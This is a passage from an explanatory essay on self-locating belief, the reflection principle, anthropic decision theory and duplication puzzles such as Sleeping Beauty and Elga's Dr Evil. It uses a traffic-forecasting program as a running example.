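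However, an equilibrium need not be the best plan. In one of their examples, a player earns 5 if she chooses L, then chooses R in a situation that looks the same, and then makes a suitable final move. Suppose she plans to always choose a worthless third option, C, in that situation. Changing just one of her choices gains her nothing, so a thirder with CDT keeps the plan and earns zero. A double halfer with EDT considers changing both choices at once, and sees that tossing a coin between L and R would earn 5/4 on average. But he can also keep a poor plan, a different one that earns 1, because improving it requires changing his choices in two kinds of situation that he can tell apart.

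Finding the best plan is NP-hard, which means that every known method can take impractically long on large games. The problem remains NP-hard even if every decision looks the same to the player and no game lasts more than three moves. Settling for a good approximation doesn't help in general. An equilibrium for a thirder with CDT is easier to find. Tewolde and colleagues prove that these equilibria are exactly the plans at which no small adjustment raises the expected payoff at a positive rate. A program can therefore search for one by repeatedly adjusting its plan in the direction that raises the expected payoff fastest, though a very precise answer may take very many steps.

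In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) add that a moderately precise equilibrium takes a reasonable amount of time to find for players who follow CDT, and for players who follow EDT if each situation has a limited number of options. They think the subject matters for AI because designers may make a system forget private data, or run it in simulation before deploying it, so that one copy acts without knowing what another has done. Such a system may be able to check that it has no local reason to change its plan, but not tell whether a much better plan exists.

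### Deciding without self-locating probabilities

A thirder who uses causal decision theory and a halfer who uses evidential decision theory can make the same bets while disagreeing about the coin, so we can't infer Beauty's credence from her bets. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) infers that self-locating probability is the wrong tool for these problems. His anthropic decision theory uses only the ordinary chance of each world, the agent's goals, and how the agent's decisions are linked to those of its copies.

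He asks what Beauty should pay for a coupon worth £1 if the coin landed tails, which she can buy each time she wakes. Suppose she cares only about some cause to which all her winnings go. At a price of x, she would spend x for nothing after heads, and gain 1 − x twice after tails. On Sunday she would therefore value a plan to buy at

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 2(1-x) = 1 - \tfrac{3}{2}x$$

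which is positive as long as the price is below two thirds of a pound. Armstrong assumes that she can commit her later selves to such a plan if they share her goals. If she cares instead about the average welfare of her waking selves, the two gains after tails count as one and her limit falls to half a pound.

For selfish agents, he imagines a machine that creates one person after heads and two after tails. The two possible people are Beauty and Snow White, and after heads the machine chooses between them at random. The answer now depends on what selfishness means. Beauty may care only about one particular body, in which case a world containing only Snow White is worth nothing to her. Or she may care about whoever has her mind when there is only one such person.

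| What Beauty cares about | Value of buying at price x | Highest price she should pay |
|---|---|---|
| A cause, or the total welfare of all copies | 1 − 3x/2 | 2/3 |
| The average welfare of the copies | 1/2 − x | 1/2 |
| Herself, as one particular body | 1/2 − 3x/4 | 2/3 |
| Herself, as whoever has her mind | 1/2 − x | 1/2 |

We would expect a limit of two thirds from a thirder and one half from a halfer. Armstrong's theory also explains why the self-sampling assumption depends so heavily on the choice of reference class, which in his theory becomes a choice of whom to care about. If Beauty cares about the average welfare of a population that includes ten other people, her limit rises from 0.50 to about 0.65, and it approaches two thirds as the population grows. Armstrong applies the same approach to the doomsday argument and concludes that we have no reason to fear extinction more than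 the ordinary probabilities warrant.

The theory extends to agents who aren't exact copies. Armstrong lets them adopt a belief about how their decisions are related if the belief comes true whenever they all hold it. "We will decide alike" can qualify, but "we will decide in opposite ways" can't for identical agents, because they would all act on it in the same way and make it false. Agents who differ and could divide the gains in several ways also need an agreed method for dividing them, which the theory doesn't provide.

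The claim that this removes the need for self-locating credences is harder to accept. The Beauty who cares only about her own body uses a thirder's credences in her calculation, because tails is twice as probable as heads among the cases in which that body exists. The Beauty who cares about whoever has her mind weighs heads and tails equally, as a halfer does. Armstrong replies that two people can differ in what they care about without either being wrong, whereas halfers and thirders believe that they disagree about a fact. Adlam goes further, holding that such bets encode only the bettor's goals.

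But an agent can want a forecast when it has nothing at stake. Beauty may wonder whether to expect heads when the researchers show her the coin, and a price for coupons doesn't answer that question unless she already knows how the price relates to her expectations. Conitzer suggests a case designed to make her choice reflect those expectations. Beauty receives chocolate as soon as she chooses, and cares about nothing beyond the next few minutes. Her choices on other days don't matter to her, so what she does should depend only on what she believes about the coin and the day. Applying Armstrong's theory would first require specifying which kind of selfishness she has, but she could reasonably object that she just wants to know how likely she is to get the chocolate.

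The bridge program has a similar problem if it publishes one figure for readers with different goals, because no single betting price suits them all. It could instead report that the coin is fair and that tails leads to two runs, and leave each reader to work out a price. That would serve the readers well, but the program would still need probabilities for what its own next camera image will show.

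## Predicting one's own future beliefs

At eight in the morning, the bridge program assigns a probability of 0.4 to a traffic jam at five o'clock. It knows that at noon it will read an upstream traffic counter and revise this figure. If it already knew the noon figure, it should presumably adopt that figure now.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen turned this thought into a rule in 1984, the reflection principle. Write Cr₀ for an agent's present credences and Cr₁ for its credences at some later time. On the supposition that its later credence in A will be r, its present credence in A should be r:

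$$Cr_0(A \mid Cr_1(A) = r) = r$$

An agent that obeys this rule treats its later self as an expert. If we weight each possible later credence by how likely the agent thinks it is, we get the principle's expected-value form:

$$Cr_0(A) = \sum_r r \times Cr_0\big(Cr_1(A) = r\big)$$

The expected-value form is weaker than the conditional form. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.5 in rain tomorrow, and knows that a hypnotist will toss a coin tonight to decide whether to make her 90 per cent sure of rain or 90 per cent sure of a dry day. Her expected future credence in rain is 0.5, the same as her current credence, so she satisfies the expected-value form. But if she learned that she would be 90 per cent sure of rain, she would learn only how the coin landed. Her credence in rain would stay at 0.5, whereas the conditional form requires 0.9.

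### Why learning has no predictable direction

Suppose an agent is sure that it will learn exactly one of the propositions E₁, E₂ and so on, which exclude each other and cover every case. It is also sure that what it learns will be true and that it will conditionalize. If Eᵢ is true, its later credence in A will then be its present credence in A given Eᵢ. Its expected later credence is

$$\sum_i Cr_0(E_i)\,Cr_0(A \mid E_i) = \sum_i Cr_0(A \text{ and } E_i) = Cr_0(A)$$

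which is the expected-value form of the principle.

Suppose the program starts with a credence of 0.4 in a jam, and the traffic counter shows heavy traffic on 90% of days that end in a jam and 40% of other days. The program then expects a heavy reading with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6. A heavy reading would raise its credence in a jam to 0.36/0.6 = 0.6, and a light one would lower it to 0.04/0.4 = 0.1. The average of these, weighted by the probability of each reading, is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.4, which equals its current credence. The program can be certain that its forecast will change, and can even think a rise more likely than a fall, but the possible fall of 0.3 is enough larger than the possible rise of 0.2 to make the expected change zero.

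*Superconditioning* (2024) proves that we can represent a move from present credences to a set of possible later ones as conditionalization, within some larger space of possibilities, if and only if the move satisfies a generalized reflection principle. An agent that foresees a net drift in its opinions must therefore expect something besides learning to happen to it.

Van Fraassen defended the reflection principle with a Dutch book argument. If the program were sure that its credence in a jam would rise from 0.4 to 0.8, a bookmaker could pay it 40 dollars at eight for a ticket worth 100 dollars if there is a jam, then sell the ticket back at noon for 80. The program would lose 40 dollars with or without a jam. When the later credence is only a possibility, a side bet on whether the agent will reach it makes the loss certain. As Rescorla recounts in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*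 (2016), some philosophers find reflection so implausible that they reject every argument from bets placed at different times. A serious drawback is that this also rules out a prominent argument for conditionalization.

### Foreseen mistakes and foreseen forgetting

*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects the best-known counterexamples to the reflection principle, which does not always fail for the same reason. David Christensen imagined a drug that makes people 99 per cent sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone about to take it should not become 99 per cent sure now, because no evidence supports the later belief.

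In William Talbott's example, a diner is eating spaghetti and knows that she will forget this meal. She will remember only that she has spaghetti on one evening in ten, so her later credence that she ate it tonight will be 0.1. Both that credence and her present near-certainty are right given the evidence she has at the time. The fault lies in the reflection principle, which requires her to defer to a later self who knows less. The bridge program would be in the same position if its operators were going to erase half its data at eleven.

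The principle can also fail when the agent forgets nothing. In an example from Frank Arntzenius, monks escort a traveller to Shangri-La either over the mountains or by sea, depending on a fair coin toss. If she goes by sea, they will replace her memories on arrival with memories of the mountains. If she goes over the mountains, she is certain of her route while on the path. When she arrives, her memories are intact, but she would have the same ones if she had come by sea, so her credence that she came over the mountains falls to one half. Her earlier certainty and her later doubt are both reasonable.

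Luc Bovens describes a small-town scientist who thinks she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis, but knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs argues that she should lower her confidence now, as reflection requires, provided she expects the later evidence to be true and not misleading. That seems right. Although she does not yet have the evidence she expects, her colleagues' record is evidence she already has that her current confidence is too high.

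### Losing track of time

If Beauty is a thirder, she gives heads a credence of 1/2 on Sunday and knows that she will give it 1/3 on Monday morning. Nobody will have tampered with her memory by then. Halfers can argue from this that her Monday credence is wrong. A thirder has to say that the reflection principle fails here and explain why.

Another case by Arntzenius is useful because it involves no amnesia or repeated awakenings. Spohn (2017) analyzes it in *The Epistemology and Auto-Epistemology of Temporal Self-Location and Forgetfulness*. A dictator jails a man at six in the evening, and a fair coin toss determines whether he will go free within a day or stay for three years. His cell has a lamp but no clock. The jailer will turn off the lamp just before midnight if the man has to stay, and otherwise will leave it on all night.

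By eleven o'clock the prisoner has only a rough idea of the time. Spohn supposes that his credence is spread over nine, ten, eleven, midnight and one o'clock in the proportions 1, 2, 3, 2, 1. He therefore gives a probability of 6/9 to its being before midnight, when the lamp is certain to be on, and 3/9 to its being midnight or later, when it has an even chance of being on. Before he takes the lamp into account, his credence that it is burning now is 6/9 + ½ × 3/9 = 5/6. If he is to be released, it burns at every hour, so when he sees it burning his credence in release becomes

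$$Cr(\text{release} \mid \text{lamp on now}) = \frac{1/2}{5/6} = \frac{3}{5}$$

A prisoner who knows how his sense of time behaves can predict this at six, because the lamp will be on at eleven however the coin lands. The table covers the rest of the night, using Spohn's figures for a prisoner who still sees the lamp on. A prisoner who sees it go off knows he will stay.

| Actual time | Credence in release if he will go free | Credence in release if he will stay | Average, as foreseen at six |
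|---|---|---|---|
| 6 p.m. | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 11 p.m. | 3/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| 1 a.m. | 36/41 | 0 | 18/41 |
| 6 a.m. | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

The prisoner's expected credence in his release rises to 0.60 before midnight, drops to about 0.44 after it, and returns to 0.50 once he is sure that midnight has passed. A bookmaker with a watch could profit from the rise by buying a ticket that pays out if the prisoner is released, paying him 50 dollars for it at six and selling it back to him for 60 at eleven. But if the prisoner knew that the bookmaker always came at eleven, he would know the time when the bookmaker arrived and would pay only 50.

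Neither of his beliefs is at fault. At six he knows that a burning lamp at eleven will mean nothing. At eleven he doesn't know that it is eleven, so the burning lamp is some evidence that he will go free. The principle goes wrong by telling him to defer to the credence he will have at a moment he won't recognize when it comes. Suppose we choose a moment he can recognize, such as when it feels to him like eleven. From where he stands at six, the lamp will then be on with probability 5/6, which will leave him with a credence of 3/5, and off with probability 1/6, which will leave him with 0. His expected credence is

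$$\tfrac{5}{6}\times\tfrac{3}{5} + \tfrac{1}{6}\times 0 = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

and reflection holds again. This supports those who think Arntzenius's cases less damaging than they look. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2004), in *Stopping to Reflect*, dispute that the cases reveal limits to conditionalization and reflection, and *Person moments make sense of anthropics*, a forum post, argues that they call for no departure from conditionalizing.

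A thirder can give a similar account of Beauty. The visitor who looks in on a random day has a ¾ chance of finding her awake, which leaves him with a credence in heads of ⅓, and a ¼ chance of finding her asleep, which raises it to 1. His average credence is therefore ¾ × ⅓ + ¼ × 1 = ½. On Sunday, Beauty expects her own credence to drop from ½ to ⅓ because she will sleep through the day on which the observation that would balance the drop could be made. A halfer will again deny that this observation belongs in the sum.

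### Correcting for an expected error

Briggs repairs the principle by adding two conditions. The agent must be certain that it will conditionalize its present credences on whatever it learns, and that what it learns will be true. If the possible pieces of evidence form a partition and the agent knows its present credences, the qualified principle follows from the probability axioms.

Few agents are that sure of themselves, so Briggs also gives a version for the rest:

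$$Cr_0(A \mid Cr_1(A) = r) = r - D_r$$

Here Dᵣ is the amount by which the agent expects a later credence of r to exceed what its evidence will warrant. Suppose you are 90 per cent sure that a magician knows how a fair coin landed, and sure that he will convince you of whatever he reports. If he reports heads, there is a 90 per cent chance that he knows, a 5 per cent chance that he guessed correctly and a 5 per cent chance that he guessed wrongly. You will then be certain of heads when you should be only 95 per cent sure. D₁ is therefore 0.05, and your current credence in heads, conditional on your becoming certain of heads, should be 0.95.

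Briggs explains why the Dutch book for reflection is weaker than the one for conditionalization by distinguishing incoherence from self-doubt. A person who believes both a claim and its negation is incoherent and bound to be wrong, while a person who believes that she holds two such beliefs is self-doubting and may be right about herself. Someone who may be drugged tonight ought to doubt herself in this way. Bets that exploit a failure to conditionalize lose money in every situation compatible with the evidence, but bets that exploit a failure of reflection are sure to lose only in situations where the agent's credences lead it to accept them. If we hold those bets fixed and let the credences vary, the agent sometimes comes out ahead.

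The prisoner fails Briggs's first condition. At six he already knows that the lamp will be on at eleven, so conditionalizing on that would leave his credence in release at 1/2, but he expects it to be 3/5 at eleven. The qualified principle therefore does not apply to him, while the corrected one subtracts 1/10 from 3/5 and gives 1/2. The corrected principle also gives the right result for one in the morning. Supposing at six that his credence at one will be 36/41, he should be certain of release, because the lamp must still be on after midnight. D is 36/41 − 1, or −5/41, and subtracting it from 36/41 gives 1.

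These answers are correct, but almost trivially so, because the formula only rearranges the definition of conditional probability. To find D, the prisoner must already know how much weight to give his later evidence. Calling his drift an expected failure to conditionalize is also a little unfair, because he does conditionalize on "the lamp is on now". The drift occurs because he no longer knows when "now" is.

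### Changes for the better and for the worse

Spohn builds that trouble into the principle. The agent classifies each change of mind it foresees as an improvement, such as learning, or a worsening, such as forgetting or drunkenness. It then defers to its later credence after an improvement and ignores it after a worsening:

$$Cr_0(A \mid Cr_1(A) = r, \text{ by an improvement}) = r$$
$$Cr_0(A \mid Cr_1(A) = r, \text{ by a worsening}) = Cr_0(A)$$

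Claims with words like "today" have to change with the date, as they do under Kim's updating rule. Spohn counts relying on one's inner sense of time as a change for the worse. Someone who fears losing track of the date by next week has no reason to doubt today's date.

The rule also applies to past beliefs. An agent that has become less able to judge a question should defer to what it used to believe. If the bridge program restarts without its data and finds in a log that its earlier run reported 0.8, it should adopt 0.8 unless it has since learned something relevant.

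Applying the principle to the prisoner, which Spohn doesn't do, shows that the prisoner can't treat the whole night as one change. On the supposition that his credence at one in the morning will be 36/41, his credence now should be 36/41 if he counts the change since six as an improvement, and should stay at 1/2 if he counts it as a worsening. The right answer is 1. To reach it, he has to split the night into losing track of time, which is a worsening, and looking at the lamp, which is an improvement.

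When a worsening is followed by an improvement, Spohn suggests asking what the agent would believe if it had undergone only the improvement. Suppose you will forget a date with the vice-president and then learn of a date with the president at the same hour. On that supposition, you should believe now that you have two dates at once. The prisoner should similarly ask what he would believe if he kept perfect track of time and then saw the lamp. At eleven his probability of release would still be 1/2, and at one he would be certain of release. Both answers are right, and Spohn's approach explains them in a way that Briggs's formula does not. However, each further cycle of loss and learning adds another "what if". Spohn admits that this becomes terribly involved and leaves the theory undeveloped. A program that loses its records every night and reads new data every morning would go through several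 cycles within days, so it would need that theory.

### An agent that cannot finish its own calculation

The prisoner can work out what he will believe in each eventuality, but some agents lack the time to compute their future beliefs. Suppose the bridge program has all its data by eight but needs four hours to run the simulation that produces its forecast. The program has access to its own code and inputs, and its noon forecast follows logically from them. The probability axioms require credence 1 in every logical truth, so an ideal agent with the same information would know the noon forecast at eight. The actual program has to estimate it, and will receive no new facts about the traffic to conditionalize on.

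*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) studies agents that assign credences to mathematical statements and revise them daily as they see more proofs and think for longer. We can treat the agent's credence in a statement as its price for a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true. The agent is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited loss. Since its algorithm can be described mathematically, the agent also assigns credences to statements about its own later prices.

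Let an efficient program pick a statement φₙ for each day n, and let f(n) be some later day, perhaps much later. Write Pₙ for the agent's credences on day n and Eₙ for its expectations on that day. The theorem called No Expected Net Update states that

$$P_n(\varphi_n) - E_n\big[P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)\big] \to 0 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty$$

This is the expected-value form of reflection, and the argument for it resembles van Fraassen's bookmaker argument. Suppose the agent infinitely often priced a statement at least 0.05 below the price it expected on day f(n). Each time, a trader could buy a ticket on the statement and sell a claim that pays whatever the ticket costs on day f(n). On that day, he would sell the ticket and use the proceeds to settle the claim. He would keep at least 0.05 each time, so his profits would grow without limit, which the definition rules out.

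A companion theorem, Self-Trust, corresponds to the conditional form. Roughly, the agent's credence today in a statement, conditional on its credence in that statement on day f(n) being above p, is at least p, with an error that vanishes in the limit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), which presents the same results, adds that the agent has only limited-precision access to its later beliefs, so the condition has to take effect gradually over a small interval around p.

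A self-referential statement shows the problem with requiring exact reflection. Let φ be the statement "on day f(n), my credence in this statement will be below one half". If the agent supposes that its later credence in φ will be at least one half, then φ is false, so its credence in φ conditional on that supposition should be 0. Exact reflection would require that conditional credence to be at least one half. A blurred threshold removes the conflict, because the later credence can settle so close to one half that the agent can't foresee which side it will fall on.

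The theorems don't bound the error on any particular day. We could replace a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with nonsense and it would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a limited profit in a million days. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the agent as learning "in a timely manner", which means that for large n it prices the statement for day n well on day n, without waiting for the proof. This doesn't guarantee that the current n is large enough. If the bridge program ran such an algorithm, its operators could not use the theorems to determine whether this morning's figure matches the program's forecast of its noon figure. The theorems also don't cover the prisoner's difficulty, because a logical inductor always has access to the current day's number.

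## Predicting what one will observe when there will be several successors

The reflection principle requires an agent to defer to its later self, so it assumes there will be only one later self. Suppose instead that while Freya sleeps tonight, a machine will scan her, destroy her body and build a hundred exact copies of her. One copy will wake in a red room and ninety-nine in blue rooms. The rooms are dark at first and feel the same, and Freya knows the whole plan. Jones and Müller (2024), in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, discuss a smaller version with one blue room and one green one.

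Tonight Freya can ask, "What colour will I see?" Tomorrow, before the lights come on, each of her successors can ask, "Which room am I in?" The successors' uncertainty is purely self-locating, because all hundred positions belong to the same world. Freya's uncertainty is harder to classify, because she knows who and where she is, what time it is, and how many rooms of each colour there will be.

### Whether Freya should expect anything in particular

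Müller (2025), in *Algorithmic idealism*, imagines a dying patient who has paid a company to scan their brain and run it on a computer. The patient asks the doctor, "Will I really wake up in the computer simulation?" The doctor, a physicalist who thinks the physical facts are all the facts there are, laughs and calls this a non-question, because there is a human being now and there will be a computer running a program later, and the patient already knows about both. He would presumably tell Freya that one successor will see red and ninety-nine will see blue, and that this leaves nothing to be uncertain about.

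The difficulty comes from personal identity. Every successor will have Freya's memories and an equal claim to be her. If each were the same person as Freya, they would all be the same person as each other, yet they will lead different lives. Jones and Müller put the problem in terms of probability. An ordinary forecast needs a single variable, "the colour Freya sees", with a single value. After the copying there is one such variable for each successor, and classical physics has no rule that determines which is Freya's.

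Experiments can't establish the rule for assigning probabilities to successors. If researchers copied a thousand people in this way, they would find a thousand successors in red rooms and 99,000 in blue ones, all of whom remembered going to sleep the night before. Someone who gave red a probability of one half would have predicted the same result as someone who gave it one in a hundred.

Müller thinks that Freya's question must have an answer. If she agrees to the procedure, she will experience something, so something must determine what it is, and he regards a physical theory as incomplete if she can't use it to work out what to expect. He is assuming that exactly one of tomorrow's hundred experiences will be Freya's, which the doctor denies. Without that assumption, nothing is left undetermined, because the plan determines all hundred experiences. Müller also argues that people may face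 such procedures within the next century and will want guidance, which would make an answer useful but doesn't show that there is one.

### Dr Evil and his duplicate

Each successor who wakes in the dark is in exactly one room but doesn't know which. Elga's argument in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* implies that she should divide her credence equally among the hundred rooms.

In Elga's story, Dr Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the Moon. The Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message saying that it has built a perfect duplicate of him in a replica of the base, that the duplicate is reading the same message, and that it will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. Dr Evil knows the Force never lies. If he could remain certain that he was the original, he could ignore the threat. Elga argues that he can't, because the duplicate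 has the same memories of growing up, even though the duplicate's are false. Dr Evil should therefore think it equally likely that he is the duplicate, and should surrender.

This is the same restricted indifference principle that Elga applied to Beauty's two tails awakenings. It covers only positions within one world, so it does not require you to take seriously the possibility of being a brain in a vat in some other possible world. But if you know that the actual world contains many brains in vats with exactly your experiences, you should suspect that you are one of them.

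To defend the principle, Elga imagines that researchers copy a man called Al while he sleeps. They also toss a biased coin with a 10 per cent chance of heads, which has no effect on the copying. The man who wakes may be Al or the duplicate, and the coin may have landed heads or tails, so he faces four possibilities. Elga argues that his credences should satisfy

$$P(\text{heads}) = P(\text{heads} \mid \text{I am Al}) = P(\text{heads} \mid \text{Al after heads, or the duplicate after tails}) = 0.1$$

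The first value holds because he has learned nothing about the coin, and the second because the coin has no bearing on who he is. The third is controversial. To support it, Elga changes the experiment so that Al wakes if the coin lands heads, the duplicate wakes if it lands tails, and the other man stays in a coma. Whoever wakes knows that he is either Al after heads or the duplicate after tails. Elga says he still knows nothing new about the coin, so his credence in heads should be 0.1.

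By the second value, "tails and Al" is nine times as likely as "heads and Al", and by the third, so is "tails and the duplicate". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally likely, and since their credences sum to 0.9, each gets 0.45. "Heads and Al" gets a ninth of that, 0.05, which leaves 0.05 for "heads and the duplicate". His total credence that he is Al is one half. The same argument works for any two of Freya's successors, so each should give 1/100 to every room and 99/100 to being in a blue one.

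A critic might say that the man who wakes from the coma experiment should trust his memories of being Al and conclude that the coin landed heads. Elga replies that the man would then be relieved to have "made it" however the coin had landed, and would be certain of an outcome that had only a 10 per cent chance.

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) object that the coma step is circular, because it is justified only for someone who already accepts indifference. Bayes' theorem shows the problem. Let p be the man's credence that he is Al before he takes into account that he is the one who woke. He would wake with probability p if the coin landed heads and 1 − p if it landed tails, so

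$$P(\text{heads} \mid \text{I woke}) = \frac{0.1\,p}{0.1\,p + 0.9\,(1-p)}$$

This equals 0.1 only if p is one half. If p is 0.9, his credence in heads should be one half.

Elga's defenders can support the coma step in another way. If researchers ran the coma experiment a thousand times, a thousand men would wake, about a hundred of them after heads. A man who gives heads a probability of 10 per cent is calibrated whether we count awakenings or experiments, since every experiment has exactly one awakening. This argument doesn't assume a value for p, but it does assume that a correct forecast by the duplicate counts for as much as one by Al.

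### Trouble with counting copies

Elga is uneasy about one consequence of his principle. Dr Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats that shared his experiences, each of which would be tortured if it surrendered. He would then think he was probably one of those brains and refuse to surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr Evil with millions. Similarly, if Freya paid for 9,800 more copies in red rooms, every successor would wake 99 per cent sure of seeing red, even though there would still be ninety-nine blue rooms.

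Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that indifference principles usually confuse uncertainty, where one has no idea which probabilities apply, with risk, where the probabilities are known, as with a fair die. He also objects that they tend to produce incoherent views in some paradoxical cases. Indifference also fails in Müller's example of infinitely many copies, where credence cannot be divided equally because equal positive shares would add up to more than 1 and shares of zero would add up to 0. Müller also supposes that each copy differs very slightly from the one before, so that the later ones hardly resemble the original. It is then unclear which copies to count.

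Jones and Müller show that indifference conflicts with two other plausible assumptions. Suppose that Freya and her friend Wigner fall asleep in a laboratory and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, there will be 99 Freyas, and if it lands tails, only one. There is one Wigner either way. Elga's principle doesn't apply directly, because heads and tails belong to different worlds, so Jones and Müller first imagine many such laboratories in one world. With a thousand laboratories, about 500 coins land heads and 500 land tails, so there are roughly 49,500 Freyas in heads laboratories and 500 in tails laboratories. Under indifference, each Freya assigns heads a probability of 0.99.

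Suppose someone tells her the number of her laboratory before the toss. The number is irrelevant to the toss, so her forecast should stay the same. She is now in the same position as if there were only one laboratory, so she should also give 0.99 in that case. Wigner, who has the same information about the experiment and uses the same theory, gives 0.5. Jones and Müller conclude that we must give up indifference, the rule against updating on irrelevant information, or the assumption that two such people should agree.

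The last is the easiest to give up, since Freya and Wigner no longer disagree if they meet. Suppose one Freya, chosen at random, goes to talk to Wigner. After tails she is certain to be chosen, while after heads her chance is only 1 in 99. Learning that she has been chosen cancels the 99 to 1 odds in favour of heads, so she agrees with Wigner.

### Many worlds and unequal branches

On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, something like Freya's copying happens whenever someone makes a measurement. Suppose a lamp flashes red or blue depending on a quantum measurement. Quantum theory assigns each outcome a number called an amplitude, and under the Born rule the outcome's probability is the square of the amplitude's size. Suppose this probability is 1/100 for red and 99/100 for blue. Both outcomes occur, in separate branches, and each branch contains a successor of the observer.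 In a long run of such measurements, red appears about once in a hundred times, whereas counting the two successors equally would give it a probability of one half.

Adlam discusses an attempt by Charles Sebens and Sean Carroll to get the right probability from self-locating uncertainty. They consider the moment after the measurement but before the observer sees the lamp. Both branches exist, and she doesn't know which one she is in. Sebens and Carroll propose replacing observer-counting with the principle that her credence in being any one of several observers with identical experiences should not depend on the state of the environment.

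Roughly, this works because a change in the environment alone could divide the blue branch into ninety-nine parts, each with the same amplitude as the red branch. If such a change can't affect her credence, and she should give equal credence to branches with equal amplitudes, then she should give 1/100 to red and 99/100 to blue. Freya's successors get the same figures by counting rooms, although the quantum observer started with only two branches.

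Adlam objects to the appeal to symmetry. No process puts the observer into one branch and not the other, so she can't use any symmetries in the process that creates the branches to work out where she is likely to be. This matters for testing many-worlds quantum mechanics. Suppose that two versions of the theory assign different amplitudes to red, and the observer sees red. Both versions imply that somebody sees red. If neither requires her to have had any particular credence in being that person, her observation doesn't favour one version over the other.

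### Forecasting from the present state alone

Müller proposes that the number of copies has no direct bearing on what Freya should expect. His theory relies on algorithmic probability, which gives more weight to data that short programs can produce. Take a universal computer U, one that can run any program, and choose the bits of its program by tossing a fair coin. The algorithmic probability of a string of data x is the chance that the computer prints x:

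$$m(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum covers every program p that prints x, and ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program contributes 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program contributes about 1/1,000,000. A program that prints a million zeros needs to contain little more than the number "one million", which takes 20 bits, while one that prints a million random bits usually has to contain them all.

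Solomonoff induction uses a related quantity to make forecasts. It gives each possible next bit the probability that a computer with random input would print that bit, given that it has already printed the bits observed so far. If a computable process generates the data, these forecasts almost certainly converge to that process's true probabilities. After a million ones in a row, the method gives a probability of about one in a million that the next bit is a zero.

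Müller reinterprets the method as a law of nature. He uses "self state" to mean the complete pattern of information that makes up an agent at one moment. His first postulate is that everything that can be said about the agent at that moment, including what follows about its past and future, depends on this state. His second is that the agent moves at random from its present state to another, with the probabilities that a universal method of induction would assign. In his simplest version, the bit model, a state is a string of zeros and ones, and the next state adds one bit with the probability given by Solomonoff induction.

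On this view, what Freya will probably see tomorrow depends only on her state tonight, so she doesn't have to work out which of tomorrow's bodies will be hers. She couldn't calculate the forecast, since she doesn't know her complete state and algorithmic probability isn't computable. Müller claims that the forecast is what she should believe if she knew her state.

The theory still has to agree with ordinary physics about ordinary events. Müller argues that it does, because a human brain contains a huge record of a world with regular laws. A good method of induction would find those laws in the record and make the same predictions as a physicist. He also tries to explain why agents seem to live in a lawful world at all. In the bit model, for any computable process, the chance that an agent's experiences settle into that process's pattern is at least

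$$2^{-K}$$

where K is the length of the shortest program for the process. Simple laws have short programs, so they have a better guarantee than complicated ones.

### Why one should never bet on being a Boltzmann brain

A Boltzmann brain is a mind that forms by chance when particles fluctuate into the right arrangement. This is extraordinarily unlikely in any one place, but in a large enough universe it happens somewhere. Some of these brains would have exactly your present experiences, with false memories of a life on Earth. Suppose a cosmological model implies that there are 10¹⁰⁰ times as many of them as ordinary brains with those experiences. Both kinds are in the same world and feel the same from the inside, so the principle of indifference implies that you should be practically certain you are a Boltzmann brain. You should then expect to disintegrate shortly or to see hot radiation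 instead of the night sky.

Since this doesn't happen, one might reject the cosmological model. Sean Carroll gives a different reason to worry about such a model. If it implies that you are probably a Boltzmann brain, it also implies that your memories of physics are probably false, so you lose your reason for believing the model.

Müller's answer follows from his second postulate. Your present state contains a long record of an orderly planet, and induction favors continuing that pattern. You would observe radiation next only if the pattern broke off at this moment. As in the example of the million ones, a program that follows the pattern and then breaks it off has to specify where to stop, which makes it longer and therefore less likely. The calculation does not depend on the number of Boltzmann brains, so Müller concludes that you should never bet on being one, even if there are 10¹⁰⁰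 of them.

Müller thinks that, strictly speaking, the question of whether you are a Boltzmann brain is confused, because you are the pattern that both Boltzmann brains and ordinary brains contain. It makes sense to bet instead on what you will observe next. He uses the same reasoning against the argument that we probably live in a computer simulation because simulated minds outnumber other minds.

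This is unlikely to reassure someone who worries about Boltzmann brains. They fear that their memories might be a poor guide to what happens next, and Müller simply stipulates otherwise in his second postulate. He can reply that all empirical science assumes that induction works, and that he has only stated the assumption precisely. But scientists usually think induction works because the world is regular, whereas Müller assumes that it works without positing a world that would explain why.

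### What the theory gives up

Algorithmic probability depends on the choice of universal computer. A program written for one computer will run on another if we add a translator, so the shortest programs for any string differ in length by no more than a fixed number of bits. If that number is 20, the probabilities can differ by a factor of about a million. This matters little for long records, because the evidence eventually outweighs any fixed factor. Müller's claim about Boltzmann brains therefore holds whichever computer we choose.

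Freya's question is about a single observation. One universal computer might make red 99 times as likely as blue, and another might do the reverse. Müller counts a result as a prediction of the bit model only if it holds for every universal computer. By that standard, the model seems to give her no probability for red, even though he introduced the theory to guide people in cases like hers.

The theory also gives up the idea that an agent has a place in an external world. For Müller, such a world is a useful description that usually fits what happens to the agent. Two people can normally share the same world. If your friend's brain contains enough information about your world, induction predicts that he will go on experiencing it, and what you see happen to him will match what he experiences.

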